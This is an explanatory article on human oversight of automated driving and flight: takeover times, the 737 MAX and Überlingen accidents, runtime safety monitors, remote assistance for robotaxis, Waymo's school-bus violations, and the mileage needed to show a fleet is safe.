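In another test, the car always stopped for a cyclist, so the driver assumed that the planner was taking the cyclist into account. The display showed that it wasn't. A backup braking system was stopping the car when it got too close. After learning this, the driver was more cautious around the cyclist.

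Even a fully attentive supervisor could have missed the fault in the cyclist test, because the car stopped every time. The supervisor would have had no reason to take over, so the record would have looked like good driving by the planner. Engineers can therefore use explanations to find faults that takeovers don't reveal and to decide what to fix.

The researchers also ran larger online studies using driving situations recorded in Las Vegas, and participants who saw the explanations were significantly better at predicting what the car would do. This is good evidence that explanations improve people's understanding of the car, which is what Victor's drivers lacked. However, Tomov says the team used an early, experimental planner with notable gaps, so the display may have revealed more faults than it would in a finished product.

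The study also did not show that explanations keep people attentive over weeks of use. Drivers could stop checking a display that is nearly always right. Reading it takes their eyes off the road, as Uber's tablet did. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* (2026) notes that researchers still have to show that the insight comes early enough for a person to intervene reliably.

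## Can a person correct an automated decision in time?

Even a supervisor who is watching the road and understands the software needs time to correct it. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) divides a driver's response into stages. The driver notices a signal, works out what it means, chooses a response, moves hands and feet to the controls, and then steers or brakes. The vehicle then takes more time to turn or slow down.

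Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stationary lorry. If the driver takes 2.5 seconds to start braking, the car covers 30 × 2.5 = 75 metres at full speed. Braking at 6 metres per second squared then takes another

v²/2a = 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres

The car therefore needs 150 metres to stop, and travels half of that distance before it starts to slow down. If the lorry is 150 metres away and the driver takes one second longer to take over, only 45 metres are left for braking, and the car hits the lorry at about 68 km/h. At half the original speed, the car could stop in about 56 metres, because the takeover distance halves and the braking distance falls to a quarter.

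### How long takeovers take

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The mean was 2.72 seconds, so the 2.5 seconds in the example is slightly short. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The slowest drivers had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry.

The meta-analysis also compared conditions within the same studies. The last column of the table converts each time difference into the distance travelled at 30 metres per second.

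| Condition | Change in average takeover time | Change in distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| More time available before the car reaches its limit | +1.35 s | +41 m |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s | +40 m |
| Looking at something else, with hands free | +0.29 s | +9 m |
| Taking over for the second time in the experiment | −1.00 s | −30 m |
| Getting a takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s | −17 m |
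| Getting an audible request, compared with a purely visual one | −1.41 s | −42 m |

The last comparison rests on five or fewer studies. The first suggests that drivers partly choose their takeover time, since those with more time use some of it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. The overall average is an unreliable guide to an owner's first emergency, because practice affects takeover time and most of the studies tested people more than once. Some studies also left out drivers who never responded, which makes the average times too short.

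Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites one that covers 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers. The average takeover time was 1.14 seconds, and averages for individual manufacturers ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. These times are much shorter than those from simulators, but the manufacturers' records probably come mostly from test drivers, who expect trouble.

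An average also doesn't show the slow responses, which matter most. Many takeovers are fairly quick, but there is a long tail of slow ones. Suppose takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, which has this skewed shape, with an average of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of one second. About 3% of takeovers would then last more than five seconds, long enough for the car in the example to travel the whole 150 metres without braking. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes may come from still rarer cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their analysis can't establish how much time is safe.

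For Level 3 cars, which must request a takeover in advance, the studies in Liang's review suggest allowing 5 to 15 seconds. On average, the takeover took 2.65 seconds and the suggested allowance left another six. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers about 260 metres in that total time, so it has to recognise the problem from that far away. Liang and colleagues propose predicting each driver's takeover time, for example from where the driver is looking, and adding a buffer. Giving everyone a very long warning could backfire, because drivers may take an early request for a false alarm.

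### Touching the controls is only the start

Many experiments stop timing the driver's response when the driver turns the wheel by more than two degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. By then the driver has begun to act, but may not yet have good control of the car.

In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) analysed data from 37 experienced drivers in a motorway simulator, where the automation handed back control either every six minutes or whenever the driver had looked away for ten seconds. After a handover, drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their position in the lane, long enough to travel more than a kilometre at the simulator's target speed of 70 mph. After the first ten seconds or so, they steered more steadily if the handover had come at a predictable time.

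Unsteady steering may not be dangerous on a wide, gently curving motorway, but it matters more if the driver has to squeeze past roadworks straight away. In Feng's example, a car asks its driver to pause a film before some roadworks. The driver glances up and says, "I'm ready", but may only be complying with the request. Asking which lane is open would be a better test, though answering also takes time.

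*Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, found that shorter takeover times were associated with harsher braking and steering, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. People react fastest when a crash is already close, so this doesn't mean that reacting quickly causes crashes. But a developer can't show that takeovers are safe just by showing that they are quick.

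### When the car gives no warning

A car can request a takeover only if it detects that something is wrong. If its software has missed a pedestrian, it will usually keep driving as if the road were clear. Researchers call this a silent failure, and the driver has to notice it without a warning.

In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020), 20 people supervised a simulated car that began to steer slightly wrongly in a bend. They left the road in only 0.25% of trials. But they were looking ahead with their hands on the wheel, the car was going only 18 mph, and each person had 192 trials to get used to failures. The researchers called their predictions for real roads a best case.

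They used the results to model a car that stops turning partway round a bend. It would leave its lane in about 1.6 seconds on a typical rural road at 60 mph, and in about 2.7 seconds on a motorway bend at 70 mph. The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds doesn't apply directly, because drivers react faster when a failure is severe. But when the researchers added one second to the response time, the model predicted that the car would leave its lane in more than 75% of these failures. One second is roughly how much faster Zhang and colleagues found people to be if they had already practised a takeover.

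In cars on sale, drivers often act without useful help from the lane-keeping system's status display. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) examined these systems in Toyota, Hyundai and Honda cars, including moments when the status read "detected" although the software's confidence was low. Drivers steered strongly within three seconds of 27% of these moments, compared with 6% when the software was confident. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how sharply the planned path turned. Drivers were apparently responding to the bend, and this kind of response only helps with dangers they can see.

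One possible remedy is to show drivers what the software has detected. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested this with 48 people in a simulator, using a display overlaid on the road ahead. One version drew boxes around detected objects, another drew the car's planned path, and a third did both. In a silent failure, a pedestrian might have no box, or the path might run straight through the pedestrian. The boxes improved situational awareness most, which in turn seemed to improve takeovers. The planned path did more to increase trust, but trust doesn't necessarily help a driver brake. Each driver also met six silent failures in one session, and a missing box is probably harder to notice after six months without a failure.

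### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Pilots usually have more room and time than drivers, but the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show that designers can badly misjudge what pilots will do with that time. The MAX had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It did this if even one of the aircraft's two sensors showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could stop the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

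According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing expected that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would readily recognise the problem, pull back on the controls and take "immediate action" to relieve the force. If the movement continued, Boeing expected them to follow a memorised procedure and switch off the electric trim, the motor that moves the stabiliser. Boeing therefore rated the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". US certification guidance allowed these assumptions.

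Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but didn't simulate the faulty sensor that could cause the movement. On the real flights, that fault also triggered alerts about airspeed and altitude, and a stall warning that shook the captain's control column. The pilots had to work out which of several apparent problems to deal with first.

In 2020, a US House committee reported that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within four seconds if MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight control software, activated by mistake. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to such an activation and had judged the result catastrophic.

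On 29 October 2018, the crew of Lion Air Flight 610 countered more than 20 nose-down movements by MCAS over about six minutes. They failed to counter some of the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 appear to have used the right switches to cut off the electric trim. The aircraft was still badly out of balance, so they had to keep pulling back on the controls. About half a minute before the crash, they seem to have switched the trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

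The Lion Air and Ethiopian crews both reacted within seconds to the first movement, so slow reflexes weren't the main problem. The Lion Air crew apparently never identified the cause. The Ethiopian crew diagnosed it partly correctly but couldn't achieve a lasting recovery. A test that measures only how soon pilots touch the controls would miss both difficulties.

### Two instructions at Überlingen

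A human correction can also be wrong even when it arrives in time. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were on course to collide near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS, the collision-avoidance system described earlier, instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.

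The Boeing's crew disconnected the autopilot about two seconds after their first TCAS instruction and began to descend. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller and also kept descending. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after that TCAS instruction, according to the official German investigation (BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004). All 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

The controller's instruction would have been reasonable if the Boeing had stayed level. But TCAS had already assigned the two aircraft opposite directions, and the controller's screen didn't show them. The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent only 13 seconds before the collision, and the Tupolev's crew never reported their TCAS instruction to climb. In effect, the controller overrode a good automated decision without knowing what it was.

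The investigators also blamed incomplete and partly contradictory rules about whether to obey TCAS or a controller. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports the view of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, that TCAS instructions take precedence over everything except dangers such as hitting the ground. Under this rule, the pilot still flies the manoeuvre but does not have to choose between two instructions in the last half minute.

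### When people do have time

The evening before Lion Air Flight 610, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. After several nose-down movements, the captain switched off the electric trim. He turned it back on, but the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off for the rest of the flight. The crew then trimmed the aircraft by hand and landed safely. This is strong evidence that people can correct even a confusing automated fault, although human correction has a poor record as a safeguard here, with one success and two crashes.

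The captain's feedback could also have protected the next crew. He told an engineer about the airspeed, altitude and control-pressure warnings, but Indonesian investigators later found no record in the aircraft's log of the shaking control column or the procedure that had stopped the stabiliser. The crew had kept their own flight safe, but the most useful lesson from it was not passed on.

Sometimes people are too slow to prevent the first injuries but quick enough to prevent a disaster. In October 2008, faulty data caused the flight computers of Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, to pitch the nose down suddenly off Western Australia. The movement threw people against the ceiling before even an alert pilot could have stopped it, and that dive and a second one injured at least 119. The crew regained control, had time to choose where and how to land, and landed about 50 minutes later with everyone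 alive.

Drivers can also have enough time. Xing saw the flashing lights at the railway crossing early enough to brake, partly because a crossing is a fixed place with a warning designed for people. A driver may have ten seconds to correct a car that plans to take the wrong exit. People are too slow to correct an automated decision mainly when the danger develops within a second or two, or when they need most of the available time to understand it.

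Reaction time hardly limits decisions such as whether a car should drive itself in fog, how fast it may pass a school, or whether a fleet should keep operating after a crash. People can still make those decisions badly. In the 132 days between the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered clearer instructions for pilots, but the aircraft kept flying with the original software.

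### Giving the fast check to a machine

The main alternative is to have a machine make the split-second correction, while people decide in advance when it should act and review its actions afterwards. The machine is usually a runtime monitor, a separate, simpler system that checks the controller during operation and can override it.

For the car approaching the lorry, a simple monitor could brake when

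d ≤ vt + v²/2a + m

where d is the distance to the obstacle, t is the monitor's own delay, a is the braking it expects and m is a spare margin. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and a margin of five metres, it brakes at 6 + 75 + 5 = 86 metres. A person who takes 2.5 seconds has to begin responding at 150 metres. The monitor can therefore leave the driver in charge for about two seconds longer and still stop the car.

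The best-known example in flight is the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which entered service on F-16 fighters in 2014. It works in four steps:

1. The computer combines the jet's position, speed and direction with a stored map of the terrain.
2. It continually predicts the path of one recovery manoeuvre, in which the jet rolls upright and pulls up hard.
3. If that path is about to run too close to the ground, the system takes control and flies the manoeuvre.
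4. Once the jet is clear of the ground, the system returns control to the pilot.

In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a hard turn, and the jet went into a steep dive. An instructor in another aircraft radioed the student to recover, but the student was unconscious and couldn't respond. The jet's automated system pulled it out of the dive, and the student survived. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots, which is much stronger evidence than a simulator study can provide.

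Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would be tempted to switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The designers therefore made the system wait until almost the last moment when a recovery would still work, and used test pilots' opinions to judge when an intervention came too early. Pilots can also override the system.

### Where a monitor fails

A monitor can respond only to dangers it can detect. The F-16 system relies on its terrain map, so it doesn't protect against another aircraft or a new radio mast.

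A false sensor reading can also make a protective system dangerous. MCAS was meant to keep the MAX's handling safe and acted faster than its pilots, but on both fatal flights it responded to a false reading. Boeing's revised version compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading, and can't push the nose down harder than pilots can counter by pulling back. People still need to be able to stop an automated check, even when it acts faster than they can.

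The monitor also needs a safe action and an accurate estimate of what that action will achieve. Suppose the road to the lorry is wet, so the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared instead of 6. The car now needs 112.5 metres to stop from full speed, but the monitor still triggers the brakes only when the lorry is 86 metres away. The car hits the lorry at about 58 km/h, even though the monitor detected the lorry perfectly.

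An F-16 heading for the ground can nearly always escape by pulling up, provided it has enough height and speed. Cars have no manoeuvre that is as reliably safe. Braking is usually right, but a car already on a railway crossing should drive off it rather than stop in front of a train. Swerving may avoid a cyclist but hit an oncoming van.

### Revising the monitor with human feedback

People can improve a monitor after the event, when they have time to think. Lukina (2024) argues in *Combining Runtime Monitoring and Machine Learning with Human Feedback* that learning methods tend to restore performance in changed conditions without ruling out safety violations, while mathematical checks tend to neglect performance. The paper proposes combining the two with models that people can interpret, but doesn't report a test on a vehicle. In 2021, Lukina, Christian Schilling and Thomas Henzinger described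 a monitor for image-recognition networks that sends unfamiliar inputs to a person to label, then adjusts its checks. In a car, a person could teach such a monitor about an unfamiliar kind of vehicle afterwards, instead of having to recognise it while travelling at 30 metres per second.

Pilots' comments have helped engineers tune the X-62A's monitor. This is a sensible use of feedback because the pilots gave their opinions between flights and the engineers could test each change before relying on it.

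But feedback about a monitor can be biased. When a car brakes hard and nothing happens, the driver often can't tell whether the monitor prevented a collision or reacted to a shadow, so drivers will complain about both. If engineers respond by making the monitor act later, they may repeat Uber's mistake of delaying braking at Tempe. Replaying each event from the sensor data, with and without the intervention, would give engineers a better basis for changing the threshold than complaints alone.

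A monitor that brings a driverless car to a safe stop also gives a person time to decide what it should do next. A remote worker may need a minute to make sense of a blocked street, and a network delay of a fraction of a second matters far less when the car is stopped than when it is travelling at 30 metres per second.

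## What happens when a driverless car asks a remote worker for help?

A driverless taxi that encounters a blocked street or a confusing signal can stop and send a question to an office worker, who may be thousands of miles away. The taxi can wait for the answer, but the answer has to be right, and the software has to use it sensibly.

According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), which draws on replies from seven companies, remote assistance works roughly like this:

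1. The car reaches a situation where its software can't proceed, or has low confidence about how to.
2. The car contacts a remote worker, who receives images and sometimes sound from the scene.
3. The worker sends back a clarification, an approval or some guidance.
4. The software uses the answer in choosing what to do. It still does the steering and braking, and the companies say it can reject the answer.
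5. If the connection fails or becomes too slow, the car is often programmed to stop somewhere safe, usually at the side of the road.

In remote driving, by contrast, the worker controls the car's movements over the network. Tesla told Markey that its workers can do this at up to 10 mph. Nearly all the other companies stressed that their workers only advise.

Network delay is a bigger problem for remote driving, because the worker sees where the car was a moment ago and each command arrives late. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car travels 4.7 metres at 35 mph but only 1.3 metres at 10 mph, so Tesla's speed limit makes sense.

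Driving slowly limits the damage but doesn't prevent mistakes. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a crash report that Tesla filed about a Model Y in Houston. The car had stopped on a dead-end residential road, and a remote worker drove it onto a grassy slope and into a tree stump at 2 mph. At that speed, a car moves less than 30 centimetres during a 300-millisecond delay, so delay probably wasn't the main cause. The worker may not have noticed the stump on the video.

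This was the first report in which Tesla listed the driver as remote, although Walford mentions two earlier incidents involving remote intervention, in July 2025 and January 2026. These three incidents aren't enough to calculate a crash rate, because Tesla hasn't disclosed how often its workers drive cars remotely.

### What seven companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026, Markey sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven refused to disclose how often their workers help the cars. Markey argues that the public needs this figure to judge how autonomous the cars are.

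Figures on how often driverless cars request help would be useful, but hard to interpret by themselves. A car that often requests help may have weak software or be suitably cautious, while one that rarely does may be very capable or may be failing to detect that it has misread a situation. Regulators would learn more if companies also disclosed how often the workers' answers were wrong and how often the software rejected them.

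Waymo's staffing puts a rough upper limit on how often its cars can ask for help. Waymo said it has about 70 workers on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. If each request took 30 seconds, a figure made up for this estimate, 70 workers with no breaks could answer 8,400 requests an hour, or 2.8 per car each hour. The real rate must be well below that if workers are to answer promptly.

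This staffing level works only if the requests are spread out. Walford reports that a power outage in December 2025 stalled nearly 1,600 Waymo cars. If that many cars requested help at once, each worker would have a queue of about 23 cars, and the last car would wait more than 11 minutes.

The companies also reported very different one-way network delays. Getting an answer takes about twice the one-way delay, plus the time the worker needs to think.

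| Company | One-way delay reported to Markey |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 milliseconds on average, 500 at worst |
| Waymo, workers in the US | 150 milliseconds |
| Waymo, workers overseas | 250 milliseconds |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from car to worker, 80 on the way back |
| Zoox | 333 milliseconds at worst |
| Aurora and Tesla | No figure |

Markey's report treats this variation as a serious risk because each company is in effect setting its own safety limit. But it acknowledges that nobody has established how much delay makes remote assistance dangerous. A delay could matter even for a car that has stopped to wait, if the scene changes just as the worker replies.

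Waymo was the only company with workers overseas. About half are in the Philippines, and Waymo requires them to have a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey objects that road rules differ between countries. Waymo argued that delay depends more on network infrastructure than on distance, but its delay was two-thirds longer for overseas workers than for domestic ones. It keeps some jobs, such as dealing with the police after a collision, for a specially trained team in the US.

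All seven companies said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, said its robotaxi wouldn't act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". When it published the report in March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that Markey had asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and was working on a law covering delay, qualifications, location and reporting. By then, a case in Austin, Texas, had cast doubt on the companies' assurance.

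### How Waymo's cars began passing school buses

American drivers have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign to pick up or drop off children. Waymo's cars also had a feature meant to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do.

According to Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car would stop or slow for a school bus, calculate that it might be in the bus's way, and drive on to clear the road. The older feature had not caused this behaviour until the new predictions triggered it. An update had therefore spread a fault across the fleet in the same way that developers distribute corrections.

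Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped beside a school bus, then drove across its front and down its other side, near children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report of the Atlanta incident. NHTSA noted in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so there had probably been other cases.

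Austin was well placed to find violations. Its school district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who passed illegally, according to School Transportation News. The cameras gave Waymo feedback from people who neither worked for the company nor rode in its cars. In Atlanta, reports depended on someone happening to see a violation.

### The software change and the recall

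Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October. On 30 October the company decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule, and it updated the cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritized clearing the road over staying stopped for a school bus.

Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter the school district's lawyers sent to Waymo on 20 November, listed 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the passes came after Waymo had assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place.

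Those five are weaker evidence against the correction than they seem, because some of the cars may not have received it yet. An incident on 1 December is harder to explain that way. A district official quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses* said the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before the car passed.

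The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo "respectfully declined to stop operating", according to the district's police chief, quoted in Phil Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, points out elsewhere that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses. Either measure would have protected children without relying on the new software.

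Waymo defended its cars by saying that they safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week and outperform human drivers (Carrier Management, 2026). Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly estimated that the cars were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at this task. A proper comparison would use the number of illegal passes per stopped bus encountered, for both Waymo and human drivers.

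Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles in early December and filed it on the 10th. The recall didn't change the cars, since all of them had received the correction in November. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all dated between 25 September and 14 November. Austin had counted 19 passes by then or soon after, so at least seven either had another cause or didn't lead to a citation that Waymo included.

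### The data-collection day

The school district also helped by holding a half-day event in a school car park in mid-December, where Waymo could record the buses' lights and stop arms. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that Waymo brought two cars and the district provided seven buses of different makes.

By mid-January, the district had reported at least four more illegal passes. *Wired* later reported the story using emails and text messages between the district and Waymo, under a headline that ended "It Didn't Work". Briefly's *A School District Tried to Help Train Waymos to Stop for School Buses* reproduces part of that account.

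That verdict may be too harsh on the event. Waymo had only about four weeks, including the holidays, to turn the recordings into tested software. The recordings also could help with only some faults. They might teach a car to recognise an unfamiliar pattern of lights, but they wouldn't correct a car that recognised the lights and drove on for another reason. Even so, the district's experience shows that a company can have plenty of feedback, a willing partner and an identified fault, and still have cars passing buses two months after its correction.

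A district police official said that human drivers often learn from one citation but that Waymo's software didn't seem to be learning from its updates, according to Developments Today's *Austin's school-bus incidents have become a test of autonomous learning claims*. Koopman says only 2% of human drivers in Austin reoffend. The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, because one person may not meet another stopped bus for weeks, while a fleet meets them every school day. But supporters of fleet learning promise that every car will learn from one car's mistake, and that didn't happen in Austin for several months.

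### The wrong answer on 12 January

Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was driving east on a five-lane street in Austin. A school bus had stopped on the other side to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from video.

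The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars in the next lane then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car went past, a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers, so the software had at first done better than the people around it. The car was right to wait, but the worker's answer led it to pass the bus. That answer may also have influenced the driver behind, who passed the bus only after the Waymo car moved.

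The NTSB hasn't said why the worker answered "No". The stop arms may have been hard to see on the video, or the worker may have been hurrying or misunderstood the question. Markey's report raises the possibility that the worker lacked an American licence or received outdated information over a slow connection, but both seem unlikely. The worker was in Michigan, and Waymo's exemption from the American licence applied to staff overseas. The reported delay for domestic workers was 150 milliseconds.

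The companies' assurance that cars reject dangerous advice also has a gap. A car can reject advice to drive into a wall if its sensors clearly detect the wall. But here the software couldn't determine whether the signals were active, so it had no firm answer to compare with the worker's.

It could still take account of how costly each mistake would be. Suppose the software gives an 80% chance that the signals are active, and workers answer such questions correctly 95% of the time (both numbers are invented). After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

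(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17

or 17%. If passing a loading bus is 100 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should go only when that chance is below about 1%. It should therefore stay where it is and request a second opinion. Even a second, independent "No" would lower the chance only to 1.1%, and two workers looking at the same unclear video may well make the same mistake. In most cases, the simplest safe policy would be to wait until the bus moves off.

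A wrong answer can do further damage if the developer trains on it. If the worker's "No" were stored as training data, it would label a loading school bus as one that cars may pass, and next time the software might drive past without requesting help. Engineers could correct the label in this case because the bus's own cameras recorded what happened, but most remote answers have no independent recording to check them against.

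The January incident also differs from the fault in the recall. In the autumn, the software itself calculated that the car should get out of the bus's way, whereas in January the car stayed put until a person gave it the wrong information. The November correction may therefore have fixed the recalled fault completely without preventing the January incident. In a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had already asked Waymo what part remote workers played in deciding whether a car could pass a stopped bus.

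More illegal passes followed on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route, and on 19 January, when children were waiting to cross. Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses* put Austin's total at 24 or more. At least five of those came in the roughly ten weeks after the district's November letter, or about one every two weeks, compared with three every two weeks before it. The winter holiday accounts for part of the drop. The correction may well have reduced illegal passes, but it didn't end them.

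### The regulator's second look

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. NHTSA wrote in the filing that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished updating the cars, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA will also assess what caused the later incidents.

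A majority of the incidents could have come after the correction even if the cars had improved, because the later period is much longer. The faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, while the period since then covers most of a school year and the start of another. If there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 25 school weeks, most would have come after the correction, even though the weekly rate had fallen by almost half. The real numbers aren't public, because NHTSA marked the total as confidential.

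News reports in November 2026 still gave Austin's count as 19, a figure that comes from the district's letter of November 2025 and excludes any later violations. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, repeated that figure and added six violations in Atlanta, although Education Week (2026) had already reported nine there in January.

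Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) adds that the company promised to answer NHTSA's questions and welcomed discussion of how recalls should work for software that keeps changing.

If the record since March is complete, it is better evidence than a company's usual reassurance. It covers about 20 school weeks, excluding the summer holiday. At the winter rate of one illegal pass every two weeks, Austin's cameras should have caught about ten in that time. Catching none would suggest a real improvement. But a citation requires someone to record the incident and issue a ticket, so a lack of citations is weaker evidence in cities whose buses have no cameras.

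If the improvement is real, its cause is unclear. Waymo may have released better software, changed the question its cars send, retrained its workers or stopped letting them decide whether a car can pass a bus. It is also unknown how many of the later incidents involved a remote worker. The NTSB is still investigating the January incident and similar ones in Austin. It opened the investigation in January 2026, and Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

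## How can a system changed by feedback be shown to be safe?

The miles a car drove before a software update are evidence about a driving policy it no longer uses. The new policy may be better overall and still fail where the old one succeeded, because the same network handles junctions, roundabouts and railway crossings, and retraining it to improve on one can make it worse at another.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that improve through their own operation, points out that a better average can hide such losses. In the tests by Ren and colleagues, the production-car policy passed 416 of 587 scenes before the update and 479 after it, a net gain of 63. The update could have fixed 63 scenes and broken none, or fixed 103 and broken 40 that the policy had passed before. Only comparing the two versions scene by scene would show which happened.

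An update can also invalidate the safeguards around a policy. Many networks give their steering command on a scale from −1 to 1, which the car converts into an angle using statistics from the training data. Suppose full scale means 20 degrees and a safety check limits the command to 0.5, or 10 degrees. If retraining changes the statistics so that full scale means 30 degrees, the same check allows 15 degrees. The survey recommends recording which version of each component the engineers checked, and marking a check as out of date when something it depends on changes.

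### How many miles would be enough?

Suppose a car has the same probability F of a fatal crash in every mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The probability of driving N miles without a fatal crash is (1 − F)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for F gives

F ≈ −ln(0.05)/N = 2.996/N, or about 3/N

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after N miles without a failure. If the true rate were higher, the chance of driving N miles without a failure would be less than 5%. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the car is safe, because that probability also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

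NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for that year. A driverless fleet would have to drive about 272 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. If one death occurred, it would need about 431 million miles.

The required mileage has hardly changed in a decade. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated 275 million miles from the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The newest figures cover only part of 2026, and one raises the requirement while the other lowers it. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter, which would require 303 million miles. *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*,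 from the NSC, a safety charity that keeps its own count, gives 1.12, which would require 267 million.

Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a given limit. Kalra and Paddock found that a developer would need to observe (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths to estimate the rate to within 20%, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate. In their example, 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles required to show the rate is below the limit, and about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion.

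Today's fleets accumulate miles much faster. At the two million miles a week that Waymo's cars were covering in late 2025, 272 million miles would take about two and a half years. But if the company replaced the software every six weeks, each version would drive only 12 million miles. Even with no deaths in those miles, the upper limit on its death rate would be 25 per 100 million miles, about 23 times the human rate.

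The formula also gives too much confidence if the miles aren't independent. A fleet that drives the same dry streets every day is partly repeating one test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that doubts about independence can eventually reduce confidence in a car even as its failure-free miles accumulate.

### When can an earlier version's miles count?

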